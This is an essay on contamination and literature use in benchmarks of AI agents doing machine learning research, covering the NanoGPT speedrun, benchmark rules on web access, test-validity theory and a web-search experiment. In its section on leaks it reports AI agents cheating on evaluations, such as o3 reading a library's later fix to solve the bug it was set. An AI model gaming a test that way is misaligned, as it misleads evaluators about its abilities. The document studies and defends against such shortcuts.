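# Literature use and prior knowledge in contamination-proof machine learning research tasks

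## What machine learning research draws on, and how benchmarks shut it out

A growing number of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test whether AI agents can do machine learning research. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code and using tools. A typical task gives the agent a dataset, some computing time and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of an image classifier or the time it takes to train a small language model.

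A benchmark score is evidence of research ability only if the agent did the work. Machine learning is an unusually public field, and many problems that would make good tasks already have a solution in a paper or a code repository. Contamination occurs when a test's answer reaches the model in any way other than by doing the work. Training contamination comes from the text the model learned from, and search-time contamination comes from pages or files the agent retrieves during the test. Benchmark designers defend against both, mostly by cutting off web access, withholding the published solution, or avoiding familiar problems.

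Human researchers also rely on prior knowledge and retrieval. For a model, prior knowledge is whatever its weights hold before the task starts. Retrieval is finding and reading outside papers, pages, code or data during the task. A defence against contamination can limit either one, and how much it does so is easier to judge against a real piece of research with a record of what it drew on.

### What went into the NanoGPT speedrun

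The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants get eight Nvidia H100 chips and must bring the model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a web dataset. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical *p* of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything else about the training.

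The records start from May 2024, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 45 minutes. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own documentation from early 2025, lists 21 records, the last just under three minutes. Progress then stalled for some months before resuming. According to *Aster* (2026), the report on an AI system, the record was 96.8 seconds by early 2026, and the system cut it to 95.2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

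The documentation cites sources for many of the changes, so one can trace where the ideas behind individual records came from. The second record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes by combining a better learning rate with rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order that the documentation lists under "modernized architecture". Anyone who followed the field could have supplied rotary embeddings from memory.

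The third record, in October 2024, is the famous one. It cut the time to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new optimizer, that is, a new rule for turning training gradients into changes to the model's weights. Let *G* be the matrix of averaged gradients for one layer, with singular value decomposition *G* = *USV*ᵀ. Muon replaces *G* with roughly *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions of the update and makes them all about equally large. Computing the decomposition exactly would have been too slow, so Muon approximates it. It starts from *X* = *G*/‖*G*‖ and repeats this step five times:

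*X* ← *aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*, with *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750, *c* = 2.0315

Muon was an original contribution, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, have since used it to train that model. But Muon also drew heavily on earlier work. Its iteration goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using the iteration to compute part of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. Bernstein sent the speedrunners a draft paper by private message, which they could not have recalled from memory or found with a search engine. The exact settings came from experiments in an earlier speedrun on small images.

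Record nine, in November 2024, cut the time from 10.8 to 8.2 minutes through several changes. One added shortcuts that carry information from early layers of the network straight to later ones, partly following a paper that Zhanchao Zhou and colleagues had posted the month before. Another put a soft cap on the model's output scores, as Google had done in Gemma 2. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, which preserves the documentation from that month, credits both sources.

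Other records came from reusing code. Record twelve cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by adopting FlexAttention, a ready-made component of PyTorch, the software library contestants use to write their programs. FlexAttention let the model work with a context of 64,000 tokens (word pieces), up from 1,024. Record seven took about a minute off the time, and its only change was a newer version of PyTorch. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of tasks from the speedrun's history and leaves out record seven for this reason.

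The mixture was much the same a year later. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contributor who made most of the changes between July and the fall of 2025 lists them and roughly estimates how much each helped. Polar Express, a more accurate replacement for Muon's iteration, came from a paper and saved about a second. Flash Attention 3, a fast implementation of the attention step, was available as public code and saved about three seconds. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, came from a 2023 paper. Masking that blocks attention across document boundaries was already common in large models such as Llama 3.

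But the same contributor warns against relying on the literature, arguing that repeatedly reading papers and applying them leaves a person drawing inspiration from the same place as everyone else. Some of the gains came from studying the trained model. One came from noticing that parts of the attention mechanism only looked back one word, and building a component that needed less compute to do that job. Another came from discovering that the program ran faster with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter than with 64, for reasons nobody has fully explained. So on a problem that many people have already worked on, known methods seem to be enough to match other contestants but not to beat them.

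As METR points out, the history also contains only the ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many papers the contestants read and tried without success, or how often a contestant would have reached the same idea without the paper. But the history does show that a fast human effort drew on old tricks, papers a few weeks old and other people's code, often within a single record.

### What each protection removes

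The bluntest protection is to cut off network access. The agent can then read only what the designers put in its environment, which makes the task closed-book, whereas in an open-book task it may retrieve other material. This stops search-time contamination, provided the seal holds, but leaves prior knowledge unchanged. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. An agent with a September 2024 cutoff that entered the speedrun in November 2024 without network access could still write rotary embeddings from memory. It could not know about the Zhou paper, and it could use FlexAttention only if somebody had installed a recent enough version of PyTorch. An agent with a 2025 cutoff, given the same task, could write out Muon from memory.

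Another approach is to keep the task private. If the problem, its test data and its solution have never been public, no model can have memorised the answer and no search will find it. A task is novel if no solution to it is known to be public. The agent can still use what it knows about similar problems and, if it has internet access, read about them. But if only the dataset is private and the problem is a standard one, the standard recipe for solving it is still available.

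Designers who lack unpublished problems can build tasks from papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff. These tasks are only temporarily novel, because models with later cutoffs may have trained on the papers. A model with search access can also find the papers online.

A related approach gives the agent the problem and data from a published paper but withholds the method, so the agent has to find its own solution. ResearchGym is one benchmark that does this. Such benchmarks remove the method only from the task files, so the model may still remember it if the paper was in its training data, and the agent may find it if it has web access.

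Rules can also make known recipes unusable. In a mild example, speedrun contestants may not alter the stream of training data. This ruled out a 2.77-minute run in January 2025 that was faster than the official record at the time, because it owed its speed to a better tokenizer.

A far stricter rule appears in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The company set two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to work on a branch of the contest where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, changing only the optimizer and related settings. In an ordinary first run, Claude Code reached 3,100 steps. The company then required every idea to pass a novelty check, which barred the agents from recombining ideas from the public leaderboard, papers and their own earlier work. Neither agent improved on the baseline under this rule.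 With the check removed and more accumulated material to build on, Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. One of the main components of that solution, Contra-Muon, came from a contestant's public code, which the agent fetched after a restart.

Prime Intellect calls the experiments "pretty yolo", and with only one attempt per agent, it is unclear whether the agents lacked originality or the check was too strict. The experiments also predate newer models. On Prime Intellect's later leaderboard for the same contest, the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, stands at 2,726 steps, and the human record is 2,600. The novelty check is still useful as an extreme case because it forbade recombination, which is how people produced a good share of the speedrun's records.

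Finally, a designer can invent a problem with made-up rules, so that the literature doesn't contain the answer but its general methods are as useful as before.

Some benchmarks restrict web access only partly. A blocklist bars the agent from opening or using certain addresses. A date filter limits search to material from before a set date. A frozen snapshot gives every agent the same stored copy of pages or papers in place of the live web.

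The table shows how the main protections affect four things that a researcher might use. Each row covers the case where its protection is the only one in place.

| Protection | Recall of the answer | Recall of general methods | Reading papers | Reusing public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Removes, apart from installed libraries and supplied files |
| Private task | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
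| Source paper newer than the knowledge cutoff | Removes, until models train on the paper | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Withheld method | Leaves, if the paper was in the training text | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Rules against known recipes | Removes, where the answer is a barred recipe | Removes in part | Leaves, but barred recipes no longer help | Removes in part |
| Invented problem | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

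The most important distinction in the table is between the first two rows, cutting network access and using a novel task. Cutting network access prevents retrieval but leaves the model's prior knowledge, including any answer it happens to remember. A novel task prevents the model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall methods. People often call a test "contamination-proof" when it uses either measure. A benchmark that combines them stops the agent from looking up or remembering the answer, but the agent also has no access to the literature and must rely on the extensive knowledge it gained before its training cutoff. Almost nothing in the table affects the second column, because general methods are stored in the model's weights and the only way to keep an agent from using them is to forbid them by rule.

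### The rules of three benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2026 are presented as shortcut-resistant tests of research ability, but their rules on web access differ widely.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September, is a closed-book benchmark of 29 open-ended tasks, including making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors and classifying birds against misleading backgrounds. The agent works for 24 hours and can submit any number of times. It sees a validation score after each submission, but its place on the leaderboard depends on a score on hidden test data, which it never sees. The benchmark's full rule on web access is "Models also have no internet access."

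Agents evidently bring many methods and fixes to a task even with no paper or repository to consult. Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 sampled rounds of work per agent as either only tuning an existing method's settings or going further with a new method or substantive fix. It classified 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds as pure tuning, compared with 7% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The agents may have remembered the methods and fixes in the other rounds or worked them out during the task, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

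DiscoBench guards against contamination mainly through the design of its tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a task generator, and DiscoBench, a fixed selection of its tasks for testing agents. Each task takes a working codebase from one area of machine learning and splits it into modules such as the optimizer, the loss function and the network architecture. The agent may rewrite only some of the modules, and the system overwrites any changes to the others before the final test. The agent develops its algorithm on one group of datasets. The system creates the final test only after the agent has finished, using different datasets whose names the agent has never seen.

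The number of possible tasks in an area with *m* modules, *d* datasets and *b* variants of the underlying setup is

*N* = 2 · 3 · *b* · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 2 stands for two kinds of starting file and the 3 for three ways of scoring. The first bracket counts the choices of modules to rewrite. The second counts the ways to sort datasets into development, test and unused, with at least one each for development and test. One branch of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with 6 modules, 13 datasets and 3 variants, yields about 1.8 billion tasks, too many for anyone to memorise the solutions. But there are only six modules, so an agent that knows good published versions of all six has useful knowledge for every one of those tasks.

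Goldie and colleagues write that limiting internet access is one possible way to mitigate contamination but that robust design is much better, so DiscoBench's defence does not depend on a network ban. They concede that this defence is incomplete, because publishing the fixed task set exposes it to future training runs and to agents that search the web. They plan a private version with datasets they have never mentioned in public.

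DiscoBench permits general methods, and weaker agents could have raised their scores by using them. Goldie and colleagues compared three open models from 2025 with a baseline built entirely from standard, well-known components. On the hidden datasets, the baseline had a rating of 1144 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and the best of the models had 998. The agents could have matched the baseline by writing out the textbook algorithms, but they often failed to do so reliably. By default, an agent starts from a nearly empty file that specifies only the module's inputs and outputs. When one of the models started from the standard code instead, on a set of quick tasks, its rate of valid solutions rose from 75.4% to 92.4%, though its algorithms often stayed close to that code. The nearly empty file therefore offers a small protection against reusing code, but the agent has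 to supply what is missing from memory.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents internet access for 20 tasks taken from 17 machine learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. The agent gets one high-end chip for 24 hours and has to approach or beat the best published result. It receives no baseline code, and the task files omit the published method and score. The paper lists internet access as "Yes" for both of the software frameworks that ran the agents. One framework starts with downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, switched off, but the agent can switch them on. The instructions describe the connection as a way to fetch pretrained models missing from a local store of 193, the newest of which dates from 2021, according to the paper. The listed constraints do not ban reading papers.

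Lupidi and colleagues call the benchmark uncontaminated, but under the current rules that describes the task files better than what the agent may already know or be able to find. The tasks draw on results published between 2020 and 2025, so a recent model's training data may well include the source papers, and an agent with internet access could look them up. The instructions also name each dataset's source repository. The designers remove the test answers from the agent's copy, but a public original may still contain them.

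Agents with an open connection did not necessarily use it to find answers, and one of the successes looks like the result of standard techniques. The task was to decide whether one sentence in a dataset called SICK follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The published method fine-tuned a single language model, RoBERTa, and scored 90.5%. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned both RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa-v3, then trained a simple statistical model to combine their outputs, and scored 93.1%. Lupidi and colleagues call the solution original, and the combination may be new for that dataset. But both models were public, and combining models in this way has long been common in data-science competitions.

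## Arguments for and against testing without outside knowledge

An agent that combines two public models to beat a published result may be doing good research or just reusing a known method, depending on which ability the benchmark's designers want to measure. Psychologists who design exams call that ability the construct, and they have names for the two main ways a test can fail to measure it.

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two problems a test can have, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A test underrepresents its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, when it leaves out an important part of that ability. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the ability. It can lower scores, as when difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge penalises weak readers,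 or raise them, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece.

Cutting an agent off from the literature risks construct underrepresentation, since finding and using earlier work is part of research. Letting the answer in risks construct-irrelevant variance, since the agent's score may then reflect knowledge of the answer rather than research ability. This can happen when an agent downloads the paper its task came from, or when an offline agent's model was trained on that paper. Messick holds that both threats affect every assessment, so a designer can reduce them but shouldn't expect to eliminate either.

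Messick also treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. AutoResearchExam, which allows no internet access, gives good evidence of what an agent can do in 24 hours with what it already knows, but weaker evidence of how it would do in a laboratory where it could read the literature. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, searching the literature is irrelevant to whether an agent can design an optimizer but highly relevant to whether it can do research.

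### The case for excluding it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the most developed argument for controlling what a system knows. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or adding training data. As an extreme example, he describes a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a dense sample of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the system uses the action stored for the most similar situation in the table. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

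Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it has been given into new skill. In outline, each task contributes

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is higher the more the solution has to differ from anything that would have been enough during training. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, *H*(*S*) the length of the shortest program that produces *S*, and *H*(*S* | *A*) the length when that program can also draw on *A*, the system as it stands at the start. Then

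priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)] / *H*(*S*)

If *H*(*S*) is 1,000 bits and a program that can draw on the system needs only 200, the priors are 0.8. A model that can write out Muon from memory would have priors close to 1 on a task whose solution is Muon. Chollet measures experience in the same units, as the new and relevant information that arrives while the system is learning. A web page containing the answer therefore counts as a very large amount of experience. An agent that reads it gets a high skill score but also a large denominator, and an ordinary benchmark measures only the skill.

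Chollet therefore recommends that tasks be new to both the system and its developers, that practice be limited, and that designers list all the prior knowledge the test assumes. His own benchmark, ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles that require little more than recognising objects, counting and simple geometry. A novel research task without web access applies some of the same principles to a much messier subject.

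But the argument only partly supports closed-book research tasks. Nobody can compute these quantities for a real language model, and Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is feasible for grid puzzles but hardly feasible for machine learning research, where even a beginner needs years of acquired knowledge. Tests that remove that knowledge also risk becoming too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

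Chollet also accepts that a plain skill score is appropriate when the task itself is the end goal. A company that wants to train its language model faster can use such a score, and has little reason to care whether the agent found the method in a paper. That matters much more to someone forecasting whether agents will advance the field beyond published work.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make a more practical version of the case in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that the generalisation worth measuring in generative AI models is performance on problems the models have never seen. Many good test problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and these lose most of their value once the test-taker knows the answer. Sculley and colleagues consider leaks the most serious danger in evaluation, worse than researchers tuning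 their systems to a much-used benchmark. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, and recommend competitions like Kaggle's as the remedy, but they also describe in detail how competitions run by careful teams have leaked.

Excluding the web also makes it easier to compare models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, had been running SWE-bench Verified, a popular bug-fixing benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading the other evaluators' published logs, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025). Even under identical settings, internet access can distort a comparison if some models take shortcuts and others don't. CAISI's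 *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that a loophole in effect penalises the models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

A test that uses only a sealed set of files is also easier to repeat, because the files stay the same while the web changes daily. An agent with web access tested in September can find papers, code and discussions of the benchmark itself that did not exist in March. But the sealed test is repeatable only for the same model, since a later model may have trained on the task or its solution. Sculley and colleagues see a basic conflict between keeping a test reproducible and keeping it free of leaks. They would treat any test as leaked once its data has been online or has been sent over the network to a model, and they would prefer a steady supply of new tasks to a fixed set that everyone can rerun.

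Some tasks can be tested offline with little loss. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and it now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. Fixing a bug in a supplied codebase may require nothing beyond those packages, but research tasks are less suited to offline testing.

### The case against

Research skill includes knowing what other people have tried. The ninth record in the NanoGPT speedrun drew on a paper published a month earlier, and the twelfth depended on a ready-made component. A contestant who had seen neither might have found other improvements, but would have been doing a different task. An agent without the literature can also spend its 24 hours on an idea that someone has already shown to fail. It also can't check whether a good idea is new, which is a routine part of writing a paper.

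CAISI accepts the general point, even when writing about how to prevent cheating. It warns that if the rules stop models from using legitimate strategies, the evaluation may fail to measure what they could do in a realistic setting. One of its own tests, in which agents attack software with a known vulnerability, had this problem because the instructions forbade agents to use anything beyond the supplied material. CAISI rewrote the rule so that agents may download and inspect the target's source code, as a human security researcher often would, but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

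Another objection is that a closed-book task favors newer models. On the speedrun as it stood before Muon, a newer model that remembers Muon has an advantage over an equally able older one that would have to invent it. Web access would make the comparison fairer, because the older model could read about Muon.

A novel task doesn't fully solve the problem, since one model may still have much more knowledge of related methods than the other. Evaluators can't simply correct for the difference, because it is very hard to establish what data a model was trained on. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets.

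Closed-book testing gives an agent credit for a paper it read during training but forbids it to read the same paper during the task. This is odd if the agent is thought to deserve a higher score for being well read, just as a well-read scientist is often a better scientist. The better defence of closed-book testing is practical. Evaluators can switch off retrieval but not memory, and controlling one of the two may be better than controlling neither. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody describes the result as a test of ability with knowledge removed.

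A closed-book score might also serve as a lower bound, on the theory that an agent should do at least as well with papers as without them. This is plausible, although reading takes time that the agent could have spent on experiments. A closed-book score doesn't show which of two agents is better, because the one that scores lower without papers may make better use of them.

### What exams of people have found

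Examiners have studied the same question in students and doctors for decades, with mixed findings on average marks. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, reviewed 37 studies and found that performance tended to be better in closed-book exams, especially when students had prepared more for them. Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues (2024), in *STEM exam performance*, pooled eight more recent studies and found that open-book marks were about 5.9 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.0). The results varied enormously from study to study. Differences in preparation make the human studies hard to interpret. Experiments on agents can avoid this problem, because an agent doesn't revise harder when it expects a closed-book exam.

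*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compares exam results from two successive years of second-year medical students at Imperial College London. The 2019 students sat the exam closed-book, and the next year's students sat an equivalent exam at home with free use of the internet. The average mark rose from 72.1% to 85.7%. It rose by 15.7 points on questions that tested factual recall and by 14.0 points on those that required understanding or application, so the gain was only slightly larger for facts, where one would expect open books to help most. The comparison is weak because the students were different, only 16 of the 128 questions were the same, and nobody supervised the exam taken at home.

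For benchmarks, whether open books change who does well matters more than whether they raise marks. The higher marks aren't enough to support the inference by Mizori and colleagues that the two formats probably test different abilities, because everyone could gain six points without changing the ranking.

The best evidence comes from *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial in which 825 American doctors took the same exam, some from memory and others with access to UpToDate, an online medical reference. Doctors with the reference took an average of 110 seconds per question, against 79 for the others. With the reference available, the questions separated strong candidates from weak ones slightly better, with an average discrimination of 0.39 against 0.34. In a statistical analysis, the same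 single underlying factor dominated the results with or without the reference.

This counts somewhat in favour of closed-book tests, since it suggests that an exam can forbid a reference work without changing what it measures. But the doctors all had long training in the field, and each question took them less than two minutes. A research project that lasts a day or more offers far more to look up and more ways to use it. UpToDate is also a single edited reference, so the trial didn't test what happens when candidates can search the whole web and perhaps find the exam's answers.

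### When looking something up is a leak

To allow retrieval without giving away the answer, a designer needs a rule for which information an agent may use. CAISI proposed one after searching its old evaluation logs for cheating. It defines solution contamination as an agent solving a task with information beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation that the task imitates. The term covers answers on the web and answers left by accident in the task's own files, but not training contamination, which CAISI treats separately.

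In practice, applying the rule means asking whether someone doing the work for the first time could have had the material. In CAISI's example, an agent has to fix an old bug in a public software library. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model downloaded the library's newest version and read how its maintainers had fixed the bug. The first programmer to work on that bug could have read the documentation but not the newest version, because it didn't exist yet.

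Hamin and Edelman, who introduce CAISI's findings, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers have implemented it, in a way that subverts the measurement. If an agent opens the source paper after finding it in an ordinary search, with no rule against doing so, the run no longer measures whether the agent could find the method on its own, whatever its motives.

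For machine learning research, the easiest case to judge is a general method, such as rotary embeddings or combining several models' predictions. Anyone working on the problem could have known about the method, so looking it up is a normal part of the research. Looking it up would leak the answer only if the task was to reinvent that method.

Whether an agent may use a paper on a nearly identical problem is harder to judge and depends largely on the paper's date. The speedrunners who set the ninth record could read the paper by Zhou and colleagues because it was already out. Had it appeared a month after the record, it would be off limits to an agent asked to repeat their work from the same starting point. An agent asked to improve on today's record could still use it, since today's contestants can read it. A designer therefore has to set a date for the situation the task imitates. Even a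 paper that is early enough may contain nearly the whole solution. Using it is then legitimate under CAISI's rule, but the task mostly measures whether the agent can find the paper and adapt its method, which may not be what the designers wanted to measure.

The withheld paper fails the test because its authors could not have read it before they did the work. Their code, later papers that describe the method, and blog posts about any of these fail for the same reason, so removing only the paper from the search results is not enough. The ban is somewhat artificial, however, because a researcher who took up the problem today would be expected to find the paper. Finding it counts as a leak only because the task puts the agent in the position of someone working before the paper existed.

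Checking dates alone doesn't catch every leak. In a Kaggle competition to predict laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data, with summary statistics and a graph. According to Sculley and colleagues, those teams used it to their advantage. They were doing the work for the first time and found the paper through what was in effect a good literature search, but it was still a leak because the organisers intended the test data to be secret. A workable rule has to account for what the designers intended as well as what a first-time researcher could have read.

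### Comparing three scores

Sorting every page an agent opens into legitimate and illegitimate material is laborious. An alternative is to run the same agent on the same tasks under three conditions and compare the scores. Let *C* be its closed-book score. Let *K* be its score with a clean corpus, meaning a frozen snapshot of literature that predates the original work and contains neither the withheld paper nor anything derived from it. Let *W* be its score with the live web. Then

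*K* − *C* ≈ the value of legitimate reading

*W* − *K* ≈ the value of leaks + the value of legitimate material missing from the corpus

Suppose *C* is 40, *K* is 48 and *W* is 60. Legitimate reading then adds about 8 points. The other 12 could come mostly from leaks, but they could also come from software documentation, discussion threads or useful papers that the corpus lacks. Someone who compared only the closed-book and live-web scores would see a 20-point gain but could not tell how much of it reflected research skill.

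One way to divide the 12 points is to read the logs, identify the pages that contained a solution, block them and run the agent again. If the score fell from 60 to 51, the blocked pages would account for about 9 of the 12 points. That figure might be too low if the agent found the same answer elsewhere, or too high if the blocked pages also contained material it was allowed to use.

The comparison works only if the conditions differ in nothing else. The agent needs the same amount of compute in each, and the search tool should work equally well on the corpus and on the web, or the difference between *W* and *K* will partly reflect the quality of the search engine. Reading also takes time. The doctors with a reference work took 39% longer per question, and an agent with a fixed 24 hours has to give up some experiments to read. The 8 points are the gain from reading minus the loss from giving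 up those experiments, and for some agents the result could be negative.

How much an agent gains from reading also depends on what it already knows. Suppose another agent scores 46 closed-book and 48 with the clean corpus. It gains only 2 points, but it may be just as good at using papers and have less left to learn from them. If its model remembers the withheld paper, the leak is already in the closed-book score, and subtracting the scores will not reveal it. The method is therefore more informative on tasks whose source papers are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

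Another difficulty is that a difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If *C* and *K* each have a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of *K* − *C* is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The 8-point gain from reading would then be less than two standard errors from zero. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks might therefore need many repeated runs to show that reading helped.

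## Experiments comparing agents with and without web search

Few benchmark designers have measured the value of reading by comparing agents with and without web access, which takes many runs. Two experiments from 2026 did so, using the same agents and tasks in both conditions. Search made almost no difference on engineering tasks, some of them in machine learning, but access to the live web increased the number of complete mathematical proofs by more than half. Most of the difference between the two results comes from what the agents could find.

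### Engineering tasks with a stored copy of the web

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Eight are in software, five in physical engineering, seven in scientific computing and six in machine learning. Three of the machine learning tasks involve training a language model: teaching an open model to solve chess puzzles, extending the length of text a small model can handle from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and training an add-on that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can generate faster. Two others involve writing faster attention code for particular Nvidia chips. The last involves finding a way to represent vibration data that reveals faults in machines the agent has never seen. In each task, the agent improves a starting solution and is scored on hidden cases. A reward of 1 means the agent reached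 an estimate of the best attainable result.

The benchmark's rule on outside knowledge is "open book, fixed toolbox". An agent may search and read a frozen snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026 and use any public method it finds there. It can't download packages, code, data or models, so it has to build everything with the tools and files already in its environment. It could retype a short piece of code from a page, but it couldn't install a component like FlexAttention, which the NanoGPT speedrunners installed.

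The designers also chose the tasks so that public work would not solve them. Each expert who proposed a task had to identify the relevant public work and describe the engineering that would remain after adapting it. Where a close public tool existed, the experts ran it from start to finish. These tools, which included standard programs for pollution plumes, earthquake location and storm surges, scored no more than 0.259. Cole and colleagues also rejected any task on which a frontier agent got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. Roughly 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark.

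In the search experiment, five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without, for 1,040 runs in each arm. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The budgets were identical, and the prompts differed only in a short passage on web access. Agents with search could make up to 50 searches and 100 page requests per run.

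Mean task reward was 0.003 higher with web search (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018). None of the 26 tasks, including the six machine learning tasks, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents had room to improve, since the five models' averages on the benchmark's main leaderboard ranged from 12% to 42% of the distance from the starting solution to the ceiling.

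But the agents used the web in only 13% of the runs that offered it. The result therefore describes the effect of offering search, which can be close to zero even if searching helps a good deal. If an unused search tool has no effect on a run, then

average effect of offering search = share of runs that searched × average effect in those runs

Dividing 0.003 by 0.13 gives an effect of about 0.02 in the runs that searched, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.14. This experiment alone can't rule out that an agent gains 14 points out of 100 by searching.

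Cole and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. They told the agents to research prior work before writing any code, even if the task looked self-contained, and to reuse what fitted. This time the agents searched in 79 of 80 runs. The comparison group had no web access and received the same instruction, except that it was told to use what it already knew and what was in the environment. The difference in task reward between the two groups was 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.035.

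An instruction to survey the options before coding might help by itself. Cole and colleagues gave this instruction to both groups, which isolated what web pages add to deliberate recall. The interval is somewhat too narrow, however. It is based on the variation among only five tasks, and the usual correction for so few widens it to about ±0.05. The comparison runs also took place two days after the others.

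Even the wider interval excludes a large benefit on these tasks. In another experiment with the same two models, also on five tasks, halving the time limit lowered scores by an average of 0.091. So any benefit from reading in the follow-up was probably not much more than half the benefit of doubling the time limit.

### What the agents did with what they read

To find out why search added so little, Cole and colleagues reviewed 363 runs in which agents had used the web, including runs from outside the two comparisons. The reviewers, who did not know the model or the score, concluded that retrieved material had changed the final submission in 110 runs. It helped in 72 of these, had an unclear effect in 35, was neutral in 3, and did harm in none. In three other runs, agents spent two hours or more on ideas from the web that they later abandoned.

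The average may have stayed the same because reading helped in too few runs to change it. Reviewers judged that reading helped in 72 runs, but if it helped at the same rate in the main experiment, where 135 of 1,040 runs used the web, it would have helped in only about 27. The reviewers' judgments also don't measure what would have happened without the web, since an agent that read about a technique and used it might have used it anyway.

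Web search often seems to have returned ideas that the model could already produce without it. The reviewers counted 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final submission, and 132 of them also appeared in runs by the same model without web access. Agents often named the relevant method before they searched for it. The remaining 48 ideas are the best candidates for ideas that search contributed, although some of them might have appeared offline in more runs.

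Much of what the agents gained from the web was technical detail. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had already planned to use a chip's specialised matrix hardware and looked up the syntax of the instruction. Nine minutes later it had a faster program that passed the checks. GPT-6.1 Sol got past a similar obstacle by finding the missing function signatures for DuckDB, a database program. Methods developed for other settings were less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol once copied a trick for computing exponentials that the installed code disables for the chip it was using. The trick made the program 2% to 20% slower, so GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it.

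Cole and colleagues conclude that the hard part is adapting known methods to the problem at hand, not getting access to published ones. This conclusion is well supported for their own tasks but much weaker for research in general, because they selected tasks on which adaptation is the hard part. A task that an agent could finish by finding the right paper would have had little chance of getting into the benchmark.

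The fixed toolbox narrows the result further. The agent can read about earlier work, but it can't adopt other people's code, as the speedrunners did, or combine pretrained models, as the AIRS-Bench agent did, unless the designers supplied the code or models. The experiment therefore tests the benefit of reading about earlier work and doesn't estimate how much agents would gain from reusing it.

### How clean the stored copy was

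A stored copy is useful for this comparison only if it does not contain the answers. OWE-Bench's snapshot predates the public release of the tasks. Some agents searched for solutions to the benchmark and found none.

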